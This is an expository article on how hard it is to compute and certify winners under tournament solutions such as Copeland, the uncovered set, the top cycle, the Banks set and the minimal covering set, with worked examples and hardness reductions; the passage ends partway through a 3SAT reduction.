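# The complexity of deciding tournament winners and the size of their certificates

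## Tournaments, winners and the meaning of hardness

A tournament records, for every two candidates, which one beat the other, with no ties. The candidates may be politicians whom voters compare or teams in a round-robin league. A tournament solution is a rule that picks a nonempty set of winners from any tournament, and social choice theorists have proposed many such rules. In the late 1980s, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick brought theoretical computer science into social choice and showed that, for some voting rules, computing the result can take too much work. One question about tournament solutions is therefore how hard it is to compute whether a given candidate wins. Much later, researchers also began to study how few of the pairwise results are enough to prove that a candidate wins.

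### From votes to tournaments

Suppose each of *n* voters ranks *m* candidates from best to worst. One candidate beats another if more than half the voters rank it higher. With an odd number of voters, no pair can tie, so the majority decisions form a tournament with *m*(*m* − 1)/2 results. It is usually drawn as a graph with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. In a 1953 paper, David McGarvey proved that every tournament can arise from votes in this way.

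Sports matches produce the same structure without voters. Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, cover both cases by letting each pair of candidates meet exactly *n* times, where a meeting is either a match or one voter's opinion. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, add a newer source, in which people click on one of two search rankings or choose between two answers from a language model.

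A candidate who beats all the others is the natural choice of winner, and is called a Condorcet winner after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Such a candidate may not exist. For example, suppose one voter ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, a second ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. The majority preferences form a cycle in which every candidate loses to another, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent.

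There may be no "best candidate", so we need another way to choose winners. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, 2008) describes this task as extending choices from pairs to larger sets. It is hard to dispute that the rule must always select somebody and must not depend on the candidates' names. The candidates in a three-candidate cycle are interchangeable, so these two conditions force every tournament solution to select all three (Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, *Tournament Solutions*).

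Authors differ slightly on what the definition should require when there is a Condorcet winner. Dickey and Terzoglou require a rule to select only the Condorcet winner. Brandt requires that the Condorcet winner be among those selected, and Brandt and colleagues impose no such condition. The difference does not affect the Copeland rule, the uncovered set or the top cycle, which all select only the Condorcet winner when there is one.

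### Three rules that look only at who beat whom

A candidate's Copeland score is the number of other candidates it beats, and the Copeland rule selects the candidates with the highest score.

Candidate *x* covers candidate *y* if *x* beats *y* and also beats everyone that *y* beats. The uncovered set consists of the candidates that nobody covers. A candidate is uncovered exactly when it can reach every other candidate in one or two wins, meaning that it beats each of them directly or beats someone who does. If *y* loses to *x*, then *x* fails to cover *y* exactly when *y* beats some third candidate *z* that *x* does not beat. Since there are no ties, *z* beats *x*, so *y* reaches *x* in two wins. Graph theorists call an uncovered candidate a king.

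The top cycle consists of the candidates that can reach every other candidate by a chain of wins of any length, without the limit of two. Equivalently, it is the smallest nonempty set whose members all beat everyone outside the set.

The following tournament, Example A, tells the three rules apart.

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b*, *c*, *d* | *e* | 3 |
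| *b* | *c*, *e* | *a*, *d* | 2 |
| *c* | *d*, *e* | *a*, *b* | 2 |
| *d* | *b* | *a*, *c*, *e* | 1 |
| *e* | *a*, *d* | *b*, *c* | 2 |

The Copeland rule selects only *a*, even though *a* lost to *e*. The uncovered set is larger and consists of *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*. Each of these reaches every candidate that beat it through one other candidate: *a* reaches *e* through *b*; *b* reaches *a* and *d* through *e*; *c* reaches *a* through *e* and *b* through *d*; and *e* reaches *b* and *c* through *a*. Candidate *a* covers *d* because it beats both *d* and *b*, the only candidate that *d* beats. The top cycle includes even *d*, which reaches *a* in three steps, through *b* and *e*. It contains all five candidates, because *a* beats *c*, *c* beats *d*, *d* beats *b*, *b* beats *e* and *e* beats *a*.

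The three sets of winners are nested here, as they are in every tournament. If *x* covers *y*, then *x* beats *y* and every candidate that *y* beats, so *x* has a higher Copeland score and *y* is not a Copeland winner. Hence every Copeland winner is uncovered. An uncovered candidate reaches every other candidate by a chain of at most two wins, so it is in the top cycle. Some candidate always has the highest Copeland score, so neither of the larger sets can be empty.

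The top cycle can be too inclusive. Brandt and colleagues note that it may contain a candidate to whom every voter prefers the same rival. The uncovered set never contains such a candidate, because if all voters rank *x* above *y*, then any majority that ranks *y* above a third candidate *z* also ranks *x* above *z*, which means that *x* covers *y*.

### Three rules that use the vote counts

A tournament leaves out how close each contest was. A weighted tournament records this with μ(*x*,*y*), the number of voters who prefer *x* to *y*, where μ(*x*,*y*) + μ(*y*,*x*) = *n* for every pair. An ordinary tournament is the case *n* = 1.

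The Borda rule adds up each candidate's votes over all its pairwise comparisons and selects the candidates with the largest total. With *n* = 1 it becomes the Copeland rule. The maximin rule scores each candidate by the fewest votes it gets in any pairwise comparison and selects the candidates with the highest score.

Example B has four candidates and five voters, who might have submitted the rankings *bacd*, *bcad*, *cadb*, *adbc* and *adcb*. Each row of the table shows how many voters prefer one candidate to each of the others.

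| | against *a* | against *b* | against *c* | against *d* | Borda total | Worst count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| *b* | 2 | – | 3 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| *c* | 2 | 2 | – | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| *d* | 0 | 3 | 2 | – | 5 | 0 |

Candidate *a* is a Condorcet winner, and both rules select only *a*. The other three candidates form a cycle in which every contest ends 3 to 2.

Borda winners and Condorcet winners can differ. Suppose three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and two voters rank *b*, *c*, *a*. Then *a* beats each rival by 3 to 2, for a Borda total of 6. *b* gets 2 votes against *a* and all 5 against *c*, for a total of 7. The Borda rule therefore selects *b*, while the maximin rule selects *a*.

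The weighted uncovered set extends covering to vote counts. In Döring and Peters's definition, candidate *x* weighted covers *y* if *x* beats *y* in their direct contest and μ(*x*,*z*) ≥ μ(*y*,*z*) for every third candidate *z*. (They write the second condition with margins of victory, which is equivalent because the margin of *x* over *z* is 2μ(*x*,*z*) − *n*.) The weighted uncovered set consists of the candidates that no other candidate weighted covers. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) traces this definition to work by Dutta and Laslier in 1999, but uses a variant that compares *x* and *y* only against the candidates that *y* beats.

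Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, combine the two conditions into the single requirement that μ(*x*,*z*) ≥ μ(*y*,*z*) for all *z*, with μ(*x*,*x*) = 0. Read literally, this includes the case *z* = *x*, which requires μ(*y*,*x*) = 0, meaning that *x* beats *y* unanimously. In Example B, *a* would then cover only *d*. They cannot have intended this, because they base their results on a description by paths, taken from Döring and Peters, that does not require unanimity.

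A later paper, *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2026), adds that at least one of the inequalities must be strict. Its results allow *x* to cover *y* when the two tie head-to-head, provided that *x* does strictly better against some third candidate. This differs from Döring and Peters only when *n* is even, because an odd number of voters cannot tie.

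With the two-part definition, *a* covers every other candidate in Example B. It beats *b*, matches *b*'s 3 votes against *c*, and has 5 votes against *d* to *b*'s 2. Similar comparisons show that it covers *c* and *d*, so the weighted uncovered set is *a* alone. In the election where Borda and maximin disagreed, *a* does not cover *b*, because *b* has 5 votes against *c* and *a* has only 3. The weighted uncovered set is therefore *a* and *b*, although *a* is a Condorcet winner and the ordinary uncovered set is *a* alone. Weighted covering is stricter than ordinary covering, so with an odd number of voters the weighted uncovered set always contains the ordinary one.

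It also contains every Borda winner, by much the same argument that put the Copeland winners in the uncovered set. If *x* weighted covers *y*, then *x* gets more votes than *y* when the two are compared directly, and at least as many as *y* does against everyone else. So *x* has a higher Borda total, and *y* is not a Borda winner.

### What it means for a problem to be hard

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Finding the winners among five candidates takes a few minutes by hand. A tournament with 50 candidates has 1,225 results, and a method whose number of steps grows like the square or cube of the number of candidates, *m*, can still handle it at once. But 50 candidates have more than 10¹⁵ subsets, and 100 candidates have more than 10³⁰, so a method that must check every subset soon becomes useless. An algorithm runs in polynomial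 time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size.

The standard classes contain yes-or-no problems. Winner determination is one: given a tournament and a candidate, does the rule select that candidate?

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Anyone given the 300 names can check the 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of that size.

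The class coNP contains the problems whose no answers all have short, checkable evidence, as yes answers do in NP. For example, suppose some results of a tournament are missing, and we ask whether a candidate will be a Copeland winner however they turn out. One way of completing the results that makes the candidate lose is enough to justify a no.

The more intricate tournament solutions involve two larger classes. Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question instantly. The algorithm must ask all its questions before it sees any answers. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside Θ₂ᵖ, which lies inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any of these classes is larger than another, not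 even that PSPACE is larger than P.

Theorists can compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. To prove that winner determination is NP-hard for some rule, one typically takes a problem already known to be NP-hard and turns each instance of it into a tournament in which a chosen candidate wins exactly when the answer to that instance is yes.

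Tournament solutions span most of this range. Dickey and Terzoglou list the Copeland rule and the uncovered set among the rules in P. Three other rules have more elaborate definitions, and winner determination is NP-complete for the Banks set, Θ₂ᵖ-complete for the Slater set and PSPACE-complete for the tournament equilibrium set. For the last two, yes answers do not always have short certificates, unless NP equals Θ₂ᵖ or PSPACE respectively.

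All such statements are conditional, because whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Fortnow believes that the classes differ and does not expect to see a proof. If a rule is NP-hard, a fast algorithm for it would also yield fast algorithms for tens of thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. NP-hardness also describes the worst case. Computational Complexity points out that P and NP could differ while existing software works well on the instances people care about. An NP-hard rule may still be easy to compute in an election with a dozen candidates.

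### Finding, recognising, listing and proving

Most of the hardness results concern winner determination, the problem of deciding whether a given candidate is a winner. A candidate who disputes the outcome needs an answer to this problem, but other users of the rule may not. A committee filling one post may be content with any winner, and someone who studies the rule may want the complete list.

Anyone who can recognise winners quickly can also list them all quickly by checking each of the *m* candidates in turn, and a complete list shows whether any particular candidate is a winner. Finding just one winner, no matter which, can be much easier. Brandt and colleagues describe how to find a member of the Banks set quickly in any tournament, even though deciding whether a particular candidate is a member is NP-complete. The fast procedure may never find the candidate in question, even if that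 candidate is a member.

Proving a win with few comparisons is a different task, in which someone who knows the whole tournament wants to convince somebody else by showing as little of it as possible. In Example A, *a*'s wins over *b*, *c* and *d* together with *b*'s win over *e* prove that *a* is uncovered, because *a* reaches everyone in at most two wins, whatever the other six results are. Contet and colleagues call such a set of results a minimal support if no result can be left out without losing the proof. They build on the framework of *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2015), which studied which candidates can or must win when part of a tournament is missing. Smaller supports are useful in practice because checking them means watching fewer matches again or calling back fewer voters.

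A minimal support has to convince someone who sees nothing else of the tournament. It differs from the evidence in the definition of NP, where the checker has the entire tournament as input and, for a rule in P, can compute the answer without further evidence. Winners can be easy to recognise even when the size of their smallest supports is hard to determine. For example, a member of the weighted uncovered set can be recognised in polynomial time by going through the definition candidate by candidate, but Contet and colleagues proved that deciding whether its membership has a support of at most a given size is NP-complete.

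## Fast algorithms for the Copeland rule, the top cycle and the uncovered set

To find the Copeland winners, an algorithm goes through the table of results row by row, counts each candidate's wins and returns the candidates with the most. In Example A it returns *a*, which has three wins. The running time is O(*m*²), which means at most a constant times *m*². This is called linear time because the table itself has about *m*² entries. If the input consists of *n* rankings instead, the algorithm must first work out the majority results, which takes O(*nm*²) steps.

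### Finding the top cycle by walking backwards

A strongly connected component is a maximal group of candidates who can all reach one another by chains of wins. For any two components of a tournament, every candidate in one beats every candidate in the other, since wins in both directions would merge the two. The components can therefore be ordered so that each beats all the later ones, and the top cycle is the first component.

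Standard algorithms find the components of any graph in linear time. The Kosaraju-Sharir algorithm makes two passes. In Example A, the first pass might start at *a* and follow wins as deep as possible, from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*. Candidate *d* beats only *b*, which the search has already visited, so *d* is finished. The search backs up to *c*, visits and finishes *e*, and then finishes *c*, *b* and *a* in that order. The last candidate to finish always belongs to the first component. The second pass starts from that candidate and moves from losers to winners. It goes from *a* to *e*, from *e* to *b* and *c*, and from *b* to *d*, so the top cycle contains all five candidates.

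For the top cycle alone, the first pass is unnecessary. As Brandt and colleagues point out, every member of the top cycle has a higher Copeland score than every candidate outside it, because members beat all outsiders and outsiders beat only other outsiders. An algorithm can therefore start with a set containing one Copeland winner and keep adding any candidate who beats someone in the set, until everyone in the set beats everyone outside it. If *a* had beaten *e* in Example A, the algorithm would have stopped at once with *a* alone. It reads each candidate's results at most once, so it also takes O(*m*²) steps.

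### Testing one candidate for the uncovered set

An uncovered candidate reaches every other candidate in one or two wins, so a search of depth two can test whether a candidate is uncovered. In Example A, the search from *d* first marks *b*, the only candidate that *d* beats. It then marks the candidates that *b* beats, which adds *c* and *e*. It never marks *a*, so *d* is not in the uncovered set. The same search from any of the other four candidates marks every other candidate.

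The search reads at most *m* rows of *m* entries, which takes O(*m*²) steps. Testing whether one candidate is in the uncovered set therefore takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than computing the Copeland winners. Repeating the test for every candidate gives the whole uncovered set in O(*m*³) steps.

### The whole uncovered set from one matrix product

Brandt and colleagues describe a faster method for computing the whole uncovered set, which they credit to Olivier Hudry. Let *M* be the matrix with a 1 wherever the row candidate beats the column candidate and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of *M*² in row *x* and column *y* is the number of candidates *z* such that *x* beats *z* and *z* beats *y*. Adding *M* counts direct wins, and adding the identity matrix *I* makes the diagonal entries nonzero, because a candidate does not have to reach itself. A candidate is uncovered exactly when its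 row of *M*² + *M* + *I* contains no zero. For Example A the sum is as follows.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *e* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The only zero is in row *d* and column *a*. It rules out *d* and also identifies *a* as the candidate that covers it.

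Squaring *M* takes almost all of the running time. The textbook method computes each of the *m*² entries separately and takes about *m*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *m*^2.81, and later work slowly lowered the exponent. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest exponent that algorithms can reach or get arbitrarily close to. Brandt and colleagues gave a running time of O(*m*^2.38) for the uncovered set, using the best bound on ω at the time.

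That figure is out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, but the proof was for exact arithmetic on complex numbers and did not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm that multiplies integer matrices in O(*m*^(9/4+γ)) operations for any γ > 0. Since *M* is an integer matrix, the same bound holds for computing the uncovered set.

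In November OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the result concerns arithmetic circuits, which combine the matrix entries by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For every *m* of at least 2, such a circuit needs at least *m*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two *m*-by-*m* matrices, even if additions are not counted.

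This does not show that computing the uncovered set takes *m*^(9/4) steps. An algorithm for the uncovered set only has to find which rows contain a zero, not the exact number of two-step routes. It may also compare numbers, manipulate bits and choose its next step based on what it has found, none of which an arithmetic circuit can do. Maier makes the same point about graph algorithms in general, whose running times are often stated in terms of ω although other methods may be faster. The known lower bound for the uncovered set is weaker. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) proves that any algorithm must look at on the order of *m*² results in the worst case. The best possible exponent therefore lies between 2 and 9/4.

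In practice, the cubic method is still the better way to compute the uncovered set. For 1,000 candidates, *m*³ is a billion and *m*^(9/4) is under six million, but Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because the constants hidden in the O-notation are enormous. If a program stores each row of *M* as a string of bits, it can combine 64 results in one machine instruction, and the cubic method then takes fewer than 16 million such instructions.

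Computing the Markov set, another tournament solution, also involves matrix multiplication. Suppose the winner of each game at a table-tennis club stays at the table and plays a randomly chosen opponent next. The Markov set consists of the candidates who win the most games in the long run. In Example A, *a* wins 19/49 of the games and *e*, the next best, wins 11/49, so the Markov set is *a* alone. Hudry showed that computing these shares has the same asymptotic complexity as multiplying matrices.

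### How well the rules run in parallel

Difficulty can be measured by running time on one processor, or by how quickly many simple processors working at the same time could find the answer. Theorists study the second measure with Boolean circuits, in which the tournament results enter as zeros and ones and pass through layers of gates. The number of layers, called the depth, corresponds to parallel time.

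The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. Constant depth means that the depth does not grow with the number of candidates. The class TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot do this kind of counting, so TC⁰ is strictly larger than AC⁰, whereas no one has proved that NP is strictly larger than P.

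Brandt and Fischer proved in *Computing the Minimal Covering Set* (2008) that membership in the uncovered set is in AC⁰, by checking all pairs of candidates for covering in parallel. A similar circuit tests whether a candidate *x* reaches every other candidate in at most two steps, which is equivalent to *x* being uncovered. The first layer has an AND gate for each two-step route from *x* to another candidate. The second layer has an OR gate for each other candidate *y*, which outputs 1 if *x* beats *y* or the AND gate for any route to *y* outputs 1. A single AND gate in the third layer outputs 1 if all the OR gates do. With five candidates, this takes 12 + 4 + 1 = 17 gates.

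The Copeland rule needs more powerful gates. A threshold gate can check that *x* scores at least as high as *y*. Its 2(*m* − 1) inputs record whether *x* wins each of its matches and whether *y* loses each of its own. At least half of them are 1 exactly when *x* has at least as many wins as *y*. In Example A, *a* has three wins and *e* has two losses, so five of the eight inputs are 1 and the gate outputs 1. An AND gate then combines the comparisons of *x* with all its rivals to decide whether *x* is a winner.

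Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein proved in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets* (2009) that deciding whether a candidate is a Copeland winner is TC⁰-complete. This puts the problem outside AC⁰, so this use of counting is unavoidable. By this measure the uncovered set is easier than the Copeland rule, although on one processor the fastest known algorithm for computing the whole uncovered set is slower than computing the Copeland winners.

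They also proved that membership in the top cycle is in AC⁰. This is less obvious, because a chain of wins may pass through every candidate, and a circuit of constant depth cannot follow it step by step. Suppose that *c* is outside the top cycle, and let *S* be the set containing *c* and every candidate that *c* can reach through a chain of wins. Nobody in *S* beats anyone outside it. The tournament among the members of *S* has an uncovered candidate *z*, who reaches all of *S* in at most two wins. So a circuit can try every candidate as *z* in parallel and check whether the candidates within two wins of *z* include *c*, leave somebody out, and beat nobody outside their group. The candidate *c* is in the top cycle exactly when no *z* passes this test.

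### The bipartisan set as the solution of a game

The uncovered set can be large, and applying the rule again to its members may remove more of them. In Example A, the first round leaves *a*, *b*, *c* and *e*. Among these four, *c* beats only *e*, while *b* beats both *c* and *e*, so *b* covers *c*. The second round leaves *a*, *b* and *e*, which form a cycle, so a third round removes nobody. Two rules that select within the uncovered set have more attractive properties than this repeated elimination, but a short search is not enough to compute them.

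The bipartisan set comes from a game in which two players each secretly name a candidate. If one player's candidate beats the other's, that player wins a point from the opponent. If both name the same candidate, nobody scores. Always naming the same candidate is a bad strategy unless that candidate is a Condorcet winner, because the opponent can name someone who beats it. The players should therefore choose at random, and they must decide how likely they are to name each candidate.

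Every tournament has exactly one optimal set of probabilities, and the bipartisan set consists of the candidates whose probability is positive. In Example A, the optimal strategy is to name *a*, *b* and *e* with probability 1/3 each, so these three form the bipartisan set. An opponent who names any of them breaks even on average. An opponent who names *c* or *d* loses 1/3 of a point on average, because *c* beats *e* but loses to *a* and *b*, and *d* beats *b* but loses to *a* and *e*.

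The probabilities can be found by linear programming, which here means solving a system of linear equations and inequalities. The *m* probabilities must be nonnegative and add up to 1. For each candidate, one inequality requires that an opponent who always names that candidate does not gain on average. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the bipartisan set is in P.

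When candidates can tie, there may be several optimal strategies. The essential set extends the bipartisan set to this case by including every candidate that some optimal strategy uses. Brandt and Fischer find all these candidates at once by maximizing ε, subject to each candidate's probability exceeding the average gain from naming it by at least ε. When ε is positive, naming a candidate that has probability zero loses on average. The resulting strategy uses every candidate in the essential set.

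They also proved that deciding membership in the essential set is P-complete. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, and theorists generally expect that parallel computing cannot speed them up much. The proof relies on ties, and Brandt and colleagues left open whether the result also holds for the bipartisan set of a tournament.

### Computing the minimal covering set

A group of candidates *B* is a covering set if no member covers another when only the results within *B* count and, whenever an outsider joins *B*, some member covers the newcomer. Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1988 that every tournament has a unique minimal covering set, which every other covering set contains.

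For twenty years nobody had an efficient algorithm for finding the minimal covering set. The economist Jean-François Laslier wrote in 1997 that it was almost impossible to find by hand with ten or more candidates. It is easy to check that a given group of candidates is a covering set but harder to check that no smaller one exists, and the obvious method goes through all the subsets.

Brandt and Fischer solved the problem with an algorithm that starts from the essential set, which always lies inside the minimal covering set.

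1. Let *B* be the bipartisan set.
2. Let *C* be the set of outsiders that would be uncovered if they joined *B* one at a time.
3. If *C* is empty, return *B*. Otherwise add the bipartisan set of the tournament among the members of *C* to *B*, and go back to step 2.

In Example A, *B* starts as {*a*, *b*, *e*}. If *c* is added to *B*, *b* covers *c*, and if *d* is added instead, *a* covers *d*. The algorithm therefore stops at once, and the minimal covering set equals the bipartisan set.

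A second round can be necessary with six candidates. Put *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* and *t* in a circle, with each beating the next two, and let *u* beat only *p* and *r*. The optimal strategy in the game is to choose each of the five in the circle with probability 1/5, because choosing *u* against it loses with probability 3/5. But no candidate covers *u*, since none beats both *p* and *r*. The algorithm therefore adds *u*, and the minimal covering set contains all six.

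Step 3 should not add all of *C*, because some of its members may turn out to be covered after others have joined. Brandt and Fischer's key lemma is that the minimal covering set of *C* lies inside the minimal covering set of the whole tournament. If a member *x* of *C* is not in the whole tournament's minimal covering set, some member *y* of that set covers *x*. If *y* were in *B*, then *x* would not be in *C*. If *y* were in neither *B* nor *C*, some member of *B* would cover *y* and hence *x*, so again *x* would not be in *C*. So *y* is in *C*. The members of *C* that are in the whole tournament's minimal covering set therefore cover all the other members of *C*, and the minimal covering set of *C* must lie among them.

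Each round adds at least one candidate, so there are at most *m* rounds. Each round solves one linear program and runs some covering tests, so the total time is polynomial.

### Covering in only one direction

Brandt and Fischer call the covering relation used so far downward covering, because it compares whom each candidate beats. Candidate *x* upward covers *y* if *x* beats *y* and everyone who beats *x* also beats *y*. In a tournament the two relations are equivalent, because anyone that *x* does not beat must beat *x*. With ties, they can differ. Brandt and Fischer's algorithm still works if covering requires both conditions, but if it requires only one, deciding whether a candidate belongs to some minimal covering set is NP-hard.

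The reason is that minimal covering sets are no longer unique. Suppose four candidates form a cycle in which *t* beats *f*, *f* beats *t*′, *t*′ beats *f*′ and *f*′ beats *t*, while *t* ties with *t*′ and *f* ties with *f*′. The pair *t* and *t*′ is a minimal upward covering set. If *f* joins them, *t* upward covers *f*, because *t* beats *f* and nobody in the group beats *t*. If *f*′ joins instead, *t*′ upward covers *f*′ for the same reason. By symmetry, the pair *f* and *f*′ is also a minimal upward covering set. If covering required both the upward and downward conditions, *t* would not cover *f*, because *f* beats *t*′ and *t* only ties with it. All four candidates would then form the only minimal covering set.

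Brandt and Fischer use this choice to represent a variable that can be true or false. They reduce from satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of several variables to have a stated value. The reduction has three parts:

- Each variable gets its own four-candidate cycle, in which choosing *t* and *t*′ means true and choosing *f* and *f*′ means false.
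- Each clause gets a candidate that loses to *t* for every variable that the clause wants true and to *f* for every variable that it wants false.
- One further candidate, *d*, loses to all the clause candidates, and all remaining pairs tie.

The candidate *d* belongs to some minimal upward covering set exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. If an assignment does, each clause candidate loses to a chosen candidate that nobody in the group beats. The chosen candidates then cover all the clause candidates and keep them out of the group, so nobody in the group beats *d*, and *d* belongs to the minimal upward covering set. If a clause fails, no chosen candidate beats its clause candidate, which then enters the group and covers *d*.

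For example, suppose the first clause is satisfied if *v*₁ is true, *v*₂ is false or *v*₃ is true, and the second is satisfied if *v*₁ or *v*₃ is false. The reduction produces 15 candidates. Making all three variables false satisfies both clauses, and the corresponding minimal upward covering set consists of *d* and the six candidates that stand for false.

The polynomial-time algorithm has no counterpart for minimal upward covering sets because it starts with candidates known to be in the answer. Different minimal upward covering sets may have no members in common, as in the four-candidate cycle, so there may be no such candidates to start with.

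Baumeister, Fischer and colleagues (2009) strengthened the hardness results in *The Complexity of Computing Minimal Unidirectional Covering Sets*. They proved that deciding whether a candidate belongs to some minimal upward or downward covering set is Θ₂ᵖ-hard. This problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems whose yes answers have short evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can check. Even testing whether a given set of candidates is a minimal upward covering set is coNP-complete.

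Finding just one minimal covering set is also hard. Every collection of results has a minimal upward covering set, but Baumeister and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one unless P equals NP. A downward covering set may not exist. Suppose *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *a* ties with *c*. Nobody beats *a*, so *a* must be in the set. If *b* is out, nobody in the set covers *c*, so *c* must be in. But once *c* is in, nobody covers *b*, so *b* must be in too, and then *b* covers *c*, which is not allowed within a covering set. If *b* is in and *c* is out, *a* covers *b*, which is not allowed either. Brandt and Fischer showed that deciding whether a minimal downward covering set exists is NP-complete, and Baumeister and colleagues showed that, unless P equals NP, finding one is intractable even when it is guaranteed to exist.

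## Recognising Banks and Slater winners

Recognising a Banks or Slater winner is hard even without ties, whereas the hardness results for covering in one direction rely on them.

### The Banks set

A group of candidates is transitive if the results among its members contain no cycle. Its members then form a chain in which each one beats all those below it. In 1985 Jeffrey Banks proposed selecting the top candidate of every chain that cannot be extended at the top because no candidate beats all its members. These candidates form the Banks set.

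In Example A, *e* beats *a* and *d*, and *a* beats *d*, so *e* is at the top of the chain *e*, *a*, *d*. Only *b* and *c* are outside the chain, and both lose to *a*. These five results prove that *e* is a Banks winner. The proof doesn't need *e*'s win over *d*, because *e* and *a* form a chain by themselves and *b*, *c* and *d* all lose to *a*.

Candidates *a*, *b* and *c* are Banks winners too, through the chains *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *e*; and *c*, *e*, *d*. Candidate *d* is not, because it beats only *b*, and *a* beats both *d* and *b*.

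The Banks set equals the uncovered set here, and it lies inside the uncovered set in every tournament. If *y* covers *x*, then *y* beats *x* and everyone that *x* beats, so *y* can extend any chain with *x* at the top.

An uncovered candidate may not be a Banks winner. Brandt and colleagues show this with an example of seven candidates. Suppose *x* beats *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, who form a cycle, and loses to *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃. Each *z* loses to the *y* with the same number and beats the other two. Then *x* is uncovered, because each *z* loses to a *y* that *x* beats. But a chain with *x* at the top can contain at most two of the *y*'s, because the three form a cycle, and the *z* with the same number as a missing *y* beats everyone in the chain.

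*The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) shows that in some tournaments, these two sets have no candidate in common. The minimal covering set, which contains the bipartisan set, always shares at least one member with the Banks set.

### Why a Banks win has a short proof

Deciding whether a candidate is a Banks winner is in NP, because a chain is a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. The chain has at most *m* members. An algorithm can check that each member beats all those below it, and then that each outsider loses to at least one member. It reads each result at most once, so the check takes O(*m*²) steps.

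Finding a chain that shows a candidate is a Banks winner can be hard, because the number of chains can grow exponentially with the number of candidates. There is also no obvious short proof that a candidate is not a Banks winner, since it would have to rule out every chain with that candidate at the top.

Woeginger (2003), in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize*, proved that deciding whether a given alternative is a Banks winner is NP-complete. The proof reduces from graph 3-colourability, the problem of deciding whether a graph's nodes can be coloured with three colours so that linked nodes differ. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2007), in *Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard*, gave a simpler reduction.

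### Turning a formula into a tournament

The simpler reduction starts from 3SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause contains exactly three literals. A literal is a variable, such as *p*, or its negation, ¬*p*. The tournament has four kinds of candidates:

- Each clause gets a level with three candidates, one for each literal, who beat each other in a cycle.
- Between each clause's level and the next is a level with a single candidate, the separator. Candidates on earlier levels beat those on later levels, except that if two literals contradict each other, the later one beats the earlier one.
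- One candidate, *d*, beats everyone on every level. The question is whether *d* is a Banks winner.
- Each level has a blocker, who beats *d* and everyone on the other levels but loses to everyone on its own level. The results between blockers do not matter.

The three clauses "¬*p* or *s* or *q*", "*p* or *s* or *r*" and "*p* or *q* or ¬*r*" produce 17 candidates, namely *d* and the following.

| Level | Candidates on the level | Blocker |
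|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬*p*, *s*, *q* | *c*₁ |
| 2 | *u*₂ (separator) | *c*₂ |
| 3 | *p*, *s*, *r* | *c*₃ |
| 4 | *u*₄ (separator) | *c*₄ |
| 5 | *p*, *q*, ¬*r* | *c*₅ |

Suppose that *d* is at the top of a chain that nobody can extend upwards. The chain contains no blockers, since they all beat *d*. It contains somebody from every level, because the blocker of a missing level would beat the entire chain. It therefore contains every separator and at least one literal from each clause.

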